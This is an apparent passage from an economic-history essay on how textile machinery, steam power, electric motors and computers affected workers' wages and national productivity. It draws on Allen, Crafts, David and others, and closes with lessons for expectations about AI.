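Workers in the cotton districts had a different experience. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, wrote that these workers stopped resisting spinning machines after riots in 1779, because growing trade soon absorbed anyone who lost work. Both accounts can be right, because a machine that triples output per worker leaves the number of jobs unchanged if sales of yarn also triple. At the rate Harley found, cotton output grew about 21-fold between 1770 and 1815, so sales grew almost as fast as output per worker.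 Woollen output grew only about two and a half times over the whole eighteenth century. Even the first jennies would have raised output per worker by more than that if they worked as well for wool as for cotton.

The new jobs were also often far from the spinners who needed them. Early mills stood by fast rivers, often in remote valleys, and later ones clustered in the northern towns. Humphries and Schneider point out that a labourer's wife in East Anglia could hardly move to a mill that had no work for her husband. Mills paid about twice what hand spinners had earned, but some were so short of willing workers that they took orphans from workhouses. Mule spinning, which came to dominate, mostly employed men. In 1851, less than 1% of the British population worked in jobs that the new machines had directly created, and more than half of these workers were men and boys.

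Schneider calls this the largest case of technological unemployment yet examined. Mokyr and many other economic historians doubt that technology has ever caused lasting unemployment on a large scale. The parish replies are strong evidence that women's work had become scarce, but they don't show why. Arable farms were also hiring fewer women by then, and the commission's survey came 37 years after Eden's. Schneider accepts that nobody can say exactly how many spinners failed to find other work. But no other trade offered rural women work on a comparable scale, and it is hard to see where several hundred thousand spinners could have found it.

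### Why weaving boomed at the same time

Spinning machines ruined hand spinners but made handloom weavers prosperous. Suppose a piece of cloth takes eight days to spin and two days to weave, and a machine then cuts the spinning to one day. The cloth now takes three days of labour instead of ten, so its price falls. If customers then buy three times as much, the weaving work rises from two days to six, while the spinning work falls from eight days to three. Weaving had become the bottleneck, the slow step that limits the effect of faster steps around it, so merchants with yarn to sell had to compete for weavers.

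Allen estimates that Britain had about 37,000 handloom cotton weavers in 1780, 95,000 in 1792 and 240,000 in 1820. In 1768, a weaver near Manchester earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage. Between 1793 and 1817, weavers earned on average about a third more than a building labourer. Acemoglu and Johnson, who draw on Duncan Bythell's 1969 history *The Handloom Weavers*, note that the trade was easy to learn and took little money to enter. Thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners. Because entry was so easy, weavers had no protection against newcomers if demand weakened.

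### The power loom

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew little about machinery, patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on it without making it pay. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1802. It averaged only 35 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute over the day, while a good handloom weaver averaged 65. Factories could still profit from it because they ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women, who earned less than handloom weavers. The new dressing machine, which coated the yarn with flour paste before weaving, also let one worker with an assistant mind two looms.

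Allen argues that the weavers' high earnings made this slow machine worth using. In the boom years, a standard 29-yard piece of printing cloth sold for about 300 pence. On Allen's model, power looms with a dressing machine could match that price at 33 picks a minute, which Horrocks's loom just exceeded. If weavers had still been earning 70% of a labourer's wage, the same piece would have cost 245 pence by hand, and the power loom would have needed about 70 picks a minute to compete. Power looms did not reach that speed until around 1820. If the model is right, the boom in hand weaving made the power loom competitive almost two decades earlier. The Irish linen industry offers some support. Wages there were much lower, and weavers still worked by hand in the 1840s, even though power looms could have done the job with minor changes. Power weaving spread rapidly in the 1850s, after famine and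 emigration had raised wages.

Power looms could compete in some fabrics before they replaced the handloom. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that hand weaving could still match power looms on one common cloth in the mid-1830s, though the result depends partly on whether a factory worker tended one loom or two. Allen's estimates show how gradual the replacement was.

| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom cotton weavers |
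|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 0% | a few hundred | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | about 14,000 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Weavers' earnings collapsed long before their numbers did. Acemoglu and Johnson write that on all the available data, weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Allen places the collapse somewhat later, after the Battle of Waterloo in 1815 and into the 1820s. On either date, power looms cannot have directly caused most of the early fall, because in 1820 they wove only a tenth of the cloth and the number of hand weavers was still rising. It is more likely that earnings first fell because too many people had entered a trade that was easy to learn.

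After 1820 the power loom explains more of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. A weaver earned what was left of the price of the cloth after the merchant had paid for yarn and other costs. In Allen's model, the cloth sells for 300 pence and the yarn costs about 189, which leaves 111 pence for the weaver and other costs. If the price of cloth fell by 10% and yarn got no cheaper, that remainder would fall by 27%. Each improvement in the power loom could therefore lower handloom weavers' pay by making cloth cheaper. Many kept weaving for less because they had few alternatives. By the middle of the century, building labourers in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as handloom weavers.

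The best-known resistance came early in this process. Between 1811 and 1816, bands of workers in the Midlands and northern England broke machines in the name of Ned Ludd, who was probably mythical, and became known as Luddites. Many were stocking-knitters or cloth finishers with other grievances, but some in Lancashire attacked power looms. Smith, in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, connects Ludd with worries about work and community that have returned with later waves of technology. Power looms wove only about 1% of cotton cloth in 1812, so they caused little of the hardship Lancashire weavers faced that year, but the weavers were right about what the looms would later do to their trade.

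### Engels' pause

The weavers' decline coincided with poor decades for British workers in general. Allen named this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. In a 2009 article, Allen estimated that output per worker rose 46% from about 1780 to 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. He argued that the new machinery increased the demand for capital faster than savings grew, so most of the gain went to profits until investment caught up.

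Textile workers alone cannot account for the gap. Allen later attributed the long argument over living standards in this period to the destruction of hand weaving and other hand trades, since building labourers' real earnings rose steadily and farm labourers' changed little. But cotton handloom weavers made up only about 4% of Britain's workforce at their peak. If they started at average pay and lost half of it, the national average would have fallen by only about 2%. Lost spinning income does not appear in a wage index at all, because the index measures only the pay of people who still have work. It therefore leaves out the income a farm labourer's family lost when his wife and daughters stopped spinning.

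Population growth may also help explain low wages. England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840. In Bouscasse and colleagues' simplest model, doubling the number of workers on the same land would lower wages by nearly 40% if nothing else changed. The real effect was smaller because land mattered less to production by then. Still, on this view, new technology kept wages from falling, which fits Crafts's findings.

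However, population growth does not easily explain why wages lagged behind output per worker. In the same model, wages are a fixed share of output per worker, so crowding reduces both by the same proportion. Population growth could have widened the gap indirectly, for example by making food more expensive relative to the goods that workers produced. It is a good explanation for why wages rose so little, but something else, such as Allen's rising profits, must explain much of the gap between the 12% rise in wages and the 46% rise in output per worker.

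One can also argue that the period is a poor guide to how new technology affects workers. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, its population was growing unusually fast, and unions were illegal for much of the time. Real wages began to rise around the 1840s, even though machines were spreading faster than ever. This is a good reason not to expect every new technology to bring sixty years of nearly flat wages, but workers may still have to wait a long time for higher pay. Even Mokyr and two co-authors, in a passage that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, accept that by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect higher productivity.

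### Acemoglu and Johnson on the weavers and AI

Acemoglu and Johnson use the weavers to challenge the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages. They think the weavers' distress probably helped change the mind of the economist David Ricardo, who had been confident that machinery would benefit workers. Their argument depends on the difference between average productivity (output per worker) and marginal productivity (what one more worker would add). Employers base pay and hiring on marginal productivity. If a mill installs machines that let ten people produce what a hundred did before, output per worker rises tenfold, but an eleventh worker might add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to raise wages.

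Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation can still help workers if it causes enough hiring in related trades, as spinning machines did in weaving, or if it comes with new tasks that people do better than machines. Such tasks became important with the railways in the 1830s and widespread only after about 1850. They add that workers also need the power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832, fewer than 10% of British men could vote.

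Acemoglu and Johnson see the same risks in AI. It may raise average productivity while replacing many workers and making the remaining jobs worse, for example through closer surveillance. A summary from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which they co-direct, says workers are more likely to benefit if AI creates new tasks for them, but that even then they will need political and bargaining power.

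The history supports the economic part of this argument better than the political part. Weavers' earnings surged in the 1790s, although most weavers had no vote and Parliament banned unions in 1799. Merchants paid them well because weavers were scarce. Their lack of political power probably mattered more later, when their earnings fell and they petitioned Parliament for help but got little.

### What a spinner could have learned in 1790

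On Crafts's estimates, British output per head in 1790 was growing about 0.35% a year, or 3.6% over a decade. That national average would have been little use to a hand spinner, and it applied equally to a Lancashire weaver who was about to enter the best 25 years in the history of the trade.

A hand spinner could have learned more from counts of machines. Colquhoun estimated that Britain had 2.4 million machine spindles in 1789. At the daily rates Maw and colleagues give for the 1790s, those spindles could produce as many hanks as about 400,000 women working full time at wheels, more than half the number of hand spinners Schneider estimates for 1770. Nearly all the spindles spun cotton, so a woman who spun wool in Suffolk might reasonably have thought her work was safe, and for some years it may have been. But an eight-year-old daughter learning to spin from her would have been 52 when the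 commission's questions reached the parishes in 1834.

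## Steam engines, electric motors and computers: decades from invention to effect

People worked the first spinning jennies and mules by hand, and Arkwright's water frame ran on a water wheel, so the machines that put hand spinners out of work did not need steam. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, half a century before the jenny, but in 1830 Britain still got as much power from water as from steam. Electric motors and computers also took decades to raise national productivity, though for partly different reasons.

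### Why steam spread slowly

Newcomen's engine pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the pressure of the outside air pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Each stroke cooled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat it, which wasted a lot of fuel. A colliery could burn coal too poor to sell, but most other businesses could not afford one of these engines. In 1769 James Watt patented an engine that condensed the steam in a separate chamber. This kept the cylinder hot and more than halved the coal needed for the same work.

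Watt's engines worked at low pressure, and higher pressure could save much more fuel. Arthur Woolf built high-pressure engines for Cornish tin mines early in the nineteenth century, because coal was very expensive there. Textile mills had no economic reason to copy them until the early 1840s, when a better design, the Lancashire boiler, became available. After 1850, advances in the theory of heat explained why high pressure saved fuel, and engineers put much more effort into high-pressure engines. Newcomen's engine burned about 30 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, and Watt's burned 12.5. High-pressure engines burned 5 in the mid-nineteenth century and only 2 in the early twentieth.

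*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) sets these figures beside estimates of how much power Britain had and what steam cost. The costs are in the prices of the time. The 1760 cost is for a Newcomen engine at a mine, and the others are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, such as Manchester.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
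|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 (cost: 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 |

Steam power cost the same in 1830 as in 1800, and a mill owner with a good site on a river had little reason to pay for coal. Water power kept growing until at least 1870. In the United States, steam did not overtake water until the 1860s.

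In 1830, steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. Few industries used steam even in 1870. Mines and cotton mills still used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services apart from transport used hardly any.

### Measuring steam's contribution to growth

To estimate what steam added to growth, Crafts used growth accounting, a way of dividing a country's growth among its sources. Economists first measure how fast output, capital and labour grew. They then multiply the growth of capital and of labour by the share of national income that each receives, on the assumption that competition makes an input's pay match what it adds to output. Any growth still unexplained is growth in total factor productivity. In symbols,

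*g*<sub>Y</sub> = *s*<sub>K</sub> × *g*<sub>K</sub> + *s*<sub>L</sub> × *g*<sub>L</sub> + *g*<sub>A</sub>

where each *g* is a growth rate, each *s* is a share of income, *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is total factor productivity. This version has no separate term for land.

Between 1831 and 1873, for example, British output grew 2.4% a year. Capital grew 2.25% a year and had a weight of 0.4, so it contributed 0.9 percentage points. Labour grew 1.25% a year and had a weight of 0.6, so it contributed another 0.75 points. The remaining 0.75 points are growth in total factor productivity.

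Steam contributed to growth in two ways. Workers had more engine power, which counts as capital growth, and steam power became cheaper, which counts as productivity growth. Crafts calculated the two contributions separately. From 1870 to 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew 3.9% a year, and income from steam engines was about 2.2% of national income. Multiplying these gives the contribution from added engine power, 0.09 percentage points of growth a year.

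Over the same forty years, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in 1900 prices. With about 9.7 million horsepower in use by the end of the period, this saved the country nearly £38 million a year, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, the saving adds another 0.05 percentage points a year, for a total of 0.14. Crafts made similar calculations for railways, which ran on steam from the start.

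| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

*Percentage points added each year to the growth of British output per worker.*

Crafts (2004) estimates that steam contributed very little before 1830 and had its peak effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Crafts's economy-wide figures imply that output per worker grew a little under 0.4% a year from 1780 to 1831, and steam accounted for less than a twentieth of that. From 1831 to 1873 growth was about 1.15% a year, and steam accounted for roughly a quarter. Most of steam's contribution in this second period came from railways. The first major line opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and by 1855 the country's railway capital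 was worth 30% of a year's national output. The contribution of stationary engines was still rising after 1870.

Growth accounting does not show how much slower growth would have been without steam. Investors who put money into engines and railways might otherwise have put it into canals and water wheels, which would also have raised output. Steam may also have helped industries in ways the two calculations miss. Crafts argues that these benefits were negligible before 1850. Inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals had already allowed Manchester and Birmingham to grow. The indirect benefits were probably larger later on, when steamships cut the cost of foreign trade and better engines let manufacturers concentrate in cities. Counting them would therefore increase steam's contribution but would not make it peak earlier.

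The figure for 1800–30 is less certain, because Crafts had to assume that steam power did not become more efficient in those years. But steam was such a small part of the economy that other plausible assumptions make little difference to the figure.

### The electric factory

Factory owners could buy electric power from the early 1880s, but most already had a steam engine or water wheel and a building designed around it. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine in such a factory turned long steel line shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. If a line shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

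Machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work followed. According to a History News Network account of the economic historian Paul David's work, factories had many floors stacked around the central engine. Belts passed between floors through holes that could also let a fire spread.

Manufacturers first used electricity to replace the engine and left everything else alone. In the mid-1890s, a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, had two large motors in its basement, next to the engines they had replaced. The motors let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but they drove the looms through the same shafts and belts as before, with 1,200 looms on one motor and 500 on the other.

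A second arrangement gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in the early 1890s, turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 departments. Managers could shut down one department without stopping the others, and new factories no longer had to be laid out along a single shaft. The arrangement usually cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel for power was only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even the best case would have lowered total costs by less than 1%.

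The largest gains came from putting a motor on each machine. This often required five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, while machines that shared a motor did not all peak at once. But owners could now arrange machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. With no shafts overhead, they could also install travelling cranes and better lighting. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Satisfied owners were probably the most likely to report, but even a fraction of that gain would have been worth far more than the coal.

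Electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899. Their share rose to 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929, according to Devine's figures. In a 1990 article, David compared this slow spread of electricity with that of the computer. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, which retells his argument, adds that only 3% of homes had electric light at the turn of the century, two decades after the invention of the light bulb.

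Productivity rose later than adoption. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew less than 1% a year for about three decades and then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

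Several things held electricity back until the 1920s:

- Old factories still worked, and few owners would scrap them early. Many waited until they needed a new building, and the investment boom of the 1920s gave them the occasion.
- Makers of machine tools had to redesign their products. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range to take individual motors.
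- Cheap power depended on large utilities. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. Ten years later they bought it for 57%, after steam turbines and regional networks had made utility power cheaper.

The surge had other causes besides electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers good reason to use labour more carefully. More workers had also been to high school, and Ford's moving assembly line was spreading. David and Wright think these changes reinforced one another, and they found that the industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital. Electricity was therefore probably one of the main causes, but nobody has cleanly separated its share from the rest.

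Steam was slow to have an effect mostly because it took so long to become cheap, whereas electricity was slow largely because its users had to rebuild their factories. Devine finds that American manufacturers switched from water to steam mainly because steam cost less or was available in more places and seasons, and that they changed little in the design of their factories. Kishtainy says that steam also required reorganisation, because workers had to move into factories, but many of those workers moved into mills that ran on water.

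### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 Robert Solow, the American economist who pioneered growth accounting, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, traces the remark to a *New York Times* book review that July. Companies had been buying computers for decades, yet American productivity was growing more slowly than before. Economists came to call this the Solow paradox.

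Crafts reproduces growth accounts by two Federal Reserve economists, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who separated the contribution of computers, software and telecommunications equipment from other sources of growth. They counted both the growing use of this equipment and productivity gains in making it.

| United States, business outside farming | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
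| Growth in output per hour, per year | 1.36% | 1.54% | 2.43% |
| Computers, software and telecommunications | 0.68 points | 0.87 points | 1.79 points |
| Everything else | 0.68 points | 0.67 points | 0.64 points |

On these figures, information technology accounts for all of the speed-up after 1995. It was already contributing half of productivity growth when Solow made his remark, but the growth rate looked poor because everything else contributed so little.

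Even in 1974–90, computing added more to annual growth than steam did in its best twenty years. Part of this difference comes from the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. Crafts estimates that this adjustment raises computing's contribution by a little under 0.2 points, but without it computing would still be ahead of steam's 0.38. Crafts suggests the real paradox may be that people expected so much of computers.

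The surge lasted about a decade. Productivity growth slowed again around 2004, in the United States and elsewhere, even though computers and phones kept improving. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, found slowdowns after that year in 27 of 32 rich countries. In Australia, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2% in 2005–2021.

### The productivity J-curve

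One explanation for such disappointing periods is that statisticians miss much of what firms produce. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that a new general-purpose technology leads firms to spend heavily on training, new procedures and in-house software. This spending creates lasting value, but much of it does not appear as an asset in company or national accounts. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, roughly in the shape of a J.

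Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce goods worth £100,000 a year. To move its customers to online ordering, the firm has ten employees stop making goods for two years and instead design the system, write new procedures and train their colleagues. From the fourth year, all 100 are making goods again, and the better system lets them produce 4% more than before.

| Year | Goods produced | Value of new system built that year | Measured output per employee | Output per employee, counting the system |
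|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10m | none | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| 2 | £9m | £1m | £90,000 | £100,000 |
| 3 | £9m | £1m | £90,000 | £100,000 |
| 4 onwards | £10.4m | none | £104,000 | £104,000 |

In years 2 and 3, a statistician who counts only goods would report a 10% fall in productivity. If the firm had instead built a £1 million machine for its own use, the machine would normally have counted as investment, and the statistician would have reported no fall. The ten employees' work appears only as a cost because nobody recorded what they made.

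The error later reverses. In year 4, measured output per employee jumps by nearly 16%. Measured total factor productivity is 4% higher than in year 1, because the measurement leaves out the £2 million of capital the firm gained with its new system. The additional £400,000 of goods is a 20% return on that capital. The firm's employees are producing more, but its actual total factor productivity is no higher than before.

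For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the amount by which measured growth in total factor productivity falls short of true growth is

*h* × *i* × (*g*<sub>I</sub> − *g*<sub>K</sub>)

where *h* is the hidden investment that goes with each pound of measured investment in the technology, *i* is that measured investment as a share of national output, *g*<sub>I</sub> is its growth rate and *g*<sub>K</sub> is the growth rate of capital. If firms spend £2 on reorganisation for every £1 of software, software investment is 2% of output, and it grows 10% a year while capital grows 3%, statisticians will understate productivity growth by 0.28 percentage points a year.

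Once investment grows no faster than capital, the error disappears, even if firms keep spending as much on reorganisation. Companies have invested in research and development at a steady rate for decades, so it produces almost no J-curve, although the hidden investment that goes with it is large (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019).

Hidden investment is hard to measure, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) infer it from share prices. If investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect assets that the accounts leave out. In earlier work that they cite, each dollar of computer equipment was associated with nearly $12 of market value, with a standard error of about $4. They conclude that counting hidden investment in computers and software raises the level of American total factor productivity to 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017.

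The method's accuracy depends on share prices. A company's market value can exceed its recorded assets because it has little competition, or because investors are too optimistic, as many were about internet companies in the late 1990s.

The timing of the J-curve also fits the Solow paradox poorly. By the estimates in the 2019 summary, the J-curve for software began only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark, and official figures understated productivity growth most at the end of that decade, when official productivity was booming. The correction also does not remove the slowdown after 2004. In the revised abstract of the working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, corrected productivity is 11.3% higher than official productivity at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher by 2017, which would add only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. If most of the 2004 gap opened during the 1990s, the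 correction adds more than that to growth in the boom years and makes the later slowdown look worse.

The J-curve is more convincing as an account of firms than of national economies. It explains why a company that is adapting well to a new technology may look less productive for several years, and why one year's productivity figures are a poor test of whether the technology works. It does not show that hidden investment was large enough to account for any particular national slowdown.

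### Comparing the delays

| Technology | Starting date | Strongest measured effect on productivity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–70, Britain | 80 to 100 years |
| Electricity | First power stations, about 1881 | 1919–29, United States | about 40 years |
| Computers | Microprocessor, 1971 | from 1996, United States | about 25 years |

The delays seem to get shorter each time, but this depends on the starting dates. Steam's delay was about 140 years if measured from Newcomen's engine, and the computer's was about 45 years if measured from the first commercial computers of the early 1950s, slightly longer than electricity's. The steam and electricity figures also come from different countries and different measures of productivity. The best evidence that countries have become quicker at using new technology is the size of computing's contribution in 1974–90,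 which does not depend on when the computer age began. Based on this comparison, Kishtainy expects AI to affect productivity sooner than earlier technologies did.

Three technologies are too few to establish a trend, but their histories suggest that a rapid fall in price can shorten the delay between invention and effect. *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, from the University of Sussex, summarises a 2021 article by Crafts as giving three causes of delay: the technology improves in small steps, the equipment that uses it gets cheaper only gradually, and firms take time to reorganise. Price was much less of an obstacle for computing than for steam, whose cost did not fall for the first three decades of the nineteenth century.

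Delays can also be shorter for countries that adopt a technology after others have developed it. British manufacturers electrified later than American ones but had caught up by the end of the 1930s. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. David and Wright attribute this speed to Britain being a follower, able to adopt a mature technology without repeating every step that had led to it. Still, total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, well above its rate before 1914 but far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright think British growth was slower partly because schools and apprenticeships had not prepared enough workers for the new factories.

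Suppliers can also help by making it easier for customers to switch. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to provide the engineering and installation free. New firms were easier to sell to than old ones because they had no engine or shafts to write off. So an economy where new firms can grow quickly will probably adopt a technology faster than one that has to wait for established firms to rebuild.

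Cheaper equipment does little to speed up the rebuilding. Manufacturers could buy good electric motors by the 1890s, but the largest gains came about thirty years later.

### Why a delay is weak evidence of later success

The lack of a visible effect on productivity does not show that a technology is simply going through the usual delay. Historians study steam, electricity and computers because all three succeeded, but technologies that failed also had no effect on productivity in their early years. More time would not have helped the railway that Isambard Kingdom Brunel built in Devon in the 1840s, which moved trains by air pressure, using a pipe between the rails. It ran for about a year before the company went back to locomotives.

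Suppose investors are excited about 20 new technologies, three of which will eventually transform the economy. If all three need forty years, then after twenty years none of the 20 will have transformed it, and each still has a 3 in 20 chance of success. If one of the three has already succeeded by then, two of the remaining 19 will succeed, so the chance for each falls to about 1 in 10. A lack of results is therefore no evidence that a technology will succeed, and may be mild evidence that it will not. The historical delays show only that a lack of results is not strong evidence of failure.

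David and Wright, who did much to develop the comparison between electricity and computers, also think history can show that it is too early to be disappointed, but not that productivity "must eventually" surge. They argue that its path depends on business decisions and public policies that nobody has made yet. They wrote this in 1999, when American productivity was already surging and they could easily have claimed that history had made it predictable.

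The J-curve cannot settle the matter either, because a firm that is wasting money on a useless technology also has higher costs and no more output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that hidden investment could be a test. If a technology leads to little of it, they say, the technology is not general-purpose, at least for now. But firms can spend heavily on reorganisation that never pays off, and share prices may take years to reflect the failure. The 2018 paper itself mentions a rival explanation, which it attributes to the economist Robert Gordon, that productivity growth is slow because the promise of recent technology is unfounded.

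People who have already changed how they work provide better evidence. In 1901, electric motors drove only a small share of American factory machinery, but Crocker could already point to factories that produced more with the same workers. Those results were a good reason to expect more from electricity as it spread, and national statistics could not have shown them. Cost trends are also useful but can mislead. The price of steam power in Manchester did not fall between 1800 and 1830, so someone following it might have concluded that the technology had reached its limit, shortly before its most important decades.

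Even a successful technology may raise growth only for a while. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, distinguish the light bulb from the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. The light bulb made work safer and easier, but it stopped adding to growth once every workplace had one. The dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and led to further inventions, including the new factory layouts. A third kind of invention, such as the microscope, can raise growth for longer still by making research more productive.

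Baily and colleagues find that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. They add that this does not guarantee faster growth, because today's growth rate still includes gains from earlier information technology. As those gains fade, overall growth will rise only if AI contributes more than they did.

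## What people at the time saw, and why slow change is hard to notice

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo published their main works between 1776 and 1817, during the Industrial Revolution. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, writes that all three were unaware of it and agreed that no such change could happen. According to Wrigley, ordinary people in the 1790s knew there was a revolution in France, but would have been astonished to learn that they were living through a more important one.

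### Why the economists expected growth to stop

Adam Smith thought, partly because of low interest rates, that Holland had nearly reached the "full complement of riches" that its soil, climate and location allowed, and that England was not far behind. In *The Wealth of Nations*, he reported that governments could borrow at 3% in England in peacetime and at 2% in Holland. Lenders accept a low rate when they have few better uses for their money, so, as Wrigley explains, Smith concluded that the Dutch were running out of profitable investments.

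Ricardo explained why such a limit should exist. As the population grew, farmers would have to plough poorer land or work the good land harder, and each extra worker or pound of capital would produce less than the last. Profits would fall until there was little reason to invest. Malthus argued that an unchecked population multiplies, while the food supply can at best grow by a fixed amount in each period.

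Ricardo did change his mind about machinery. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* conceding that machines could harm workers, because an employer might pay for them with money that would otherwise have gone on wages. But he still expected the limited supply of land to stop growth. John Stuart Mill was still worried about land in the middle of the century, when coal supplied about nine tenths of the energy used in England and Wales. He argued that manufacturing would eventually face the same limit as farming because its materials came from the land.

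Most other educated people noticed no more than the economists did. *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution* (Riello and O'Brien, 2004) includes Jane Austen, Keats, Wordsworth and Edmund Burke among those who seemed unaware of living through a transition to a modern world. This was partly because the ruling classes spent most of the year in the countryside, with seasons in London and Bath, and much of the South, East Anglia and Wales still looked as it always had. Politicians knew something about industry but paid more attention to figures on overseas trade.

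Before the first census in 1801, a significant minority of educated people thought England's population was stagnant or falling. It had actually grown by about half since 1750, or about 0.8% a year. Output per head rose less than half as fast, so people could easily have missed that too.

An essay from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, describes an imaginary English day labourer who was born in 1760 and died in 1820. He might have known of the new engines and machines only by hearsay, and spent his whole life digging ditches and carrying loads. This is plausible for the labourer, but if his wife had spun for a living, she would have noticed much more of the change than he did.

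### People who did see a break

Some people did announce great changes, and several called them a revolution. *Britain's Political, Cultural & Industrial Revolutions* (Corfield 2014) collects many of their remarks. In 1788 the agricultural writer Arthur Young saw machine spinning move from cotton to wool and wrote that "a revolution is making". In 1807 the poet Robert Southey, posing as a Spanish traveller, wrote that perhaps no kingdom had ever changed so much in so few years without a violent upheaval as England had since 1760. The changes he listed included canals, faster travel, a London twice its former size and the steam engine, which he thought almost as important as printing.

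Steam had done very little for the economy by then, so Southey must have been judging the engine by what it could do. He was right about its importance several decades before its effects could have confirmed his view.

But Corfield's collection also includes a writer in the *Gentleman's Magazine* who declared in 1754 that England was no more like the England of thirty years earlier than it was like Borneo or Madagascar. He wrote before the spinning jenny, when output per head was growing about 0.3% a year. Daniel Defoe had announced a "Revolution of Trade" in 1728. If people in every generation say that everything has changed, some will happen to say it when it is true. Specific remarks like Young's are therefore better evidence than sweeping ones. Young named a technique and the industry it was moving into, and readers could have checked both.

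Several of the better observers had seen the machines for themselves. Patrick Colquhoun, who had estimated the number of spindles in the 1780s, wrote in 1806 that manufactures had progressed so rapidly over the previous thirty years that it exceeded "all credibility", as Berg and Hudson report. Robert Owen ran a large cotton mill at New Lanark in Scotland and wrote a pamphlet in 1815 about the effects of the "manufacturing system". The mathematician Charles Babbage spent years visiting workshops and factories before he published *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* in 1832. The essayist Thomas Carlyle had no such experience, but in 1829 he called his time the "Age of Machinery" and worried about what it was doing to people's minds. The change was becoming hard to miss by 1832, when power looms wove more than half of Britain's cotton cloth.

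These observers do not contradict Wrigley, because people could notice the machines without expecting growth to last. Owen wrote in 1820 that Britain's powers of production had increased enormously, though nobody had the data to measure the increase. He added that workers could no longer afford the comforts their labour had once bought them. This is a gloomier version of what Allen later called Engels' pause, and Owen did not predict that ordinary incomes would rise for two centuries.

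In the 1830s, the pamphleteer J. A. Etzler predicted abundance for everyone, in "a paradise beyond the common conceptions", and promised to show how people could create it within ten years. His timeline was an early example of what forecasters call Amara's law, the tendency to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

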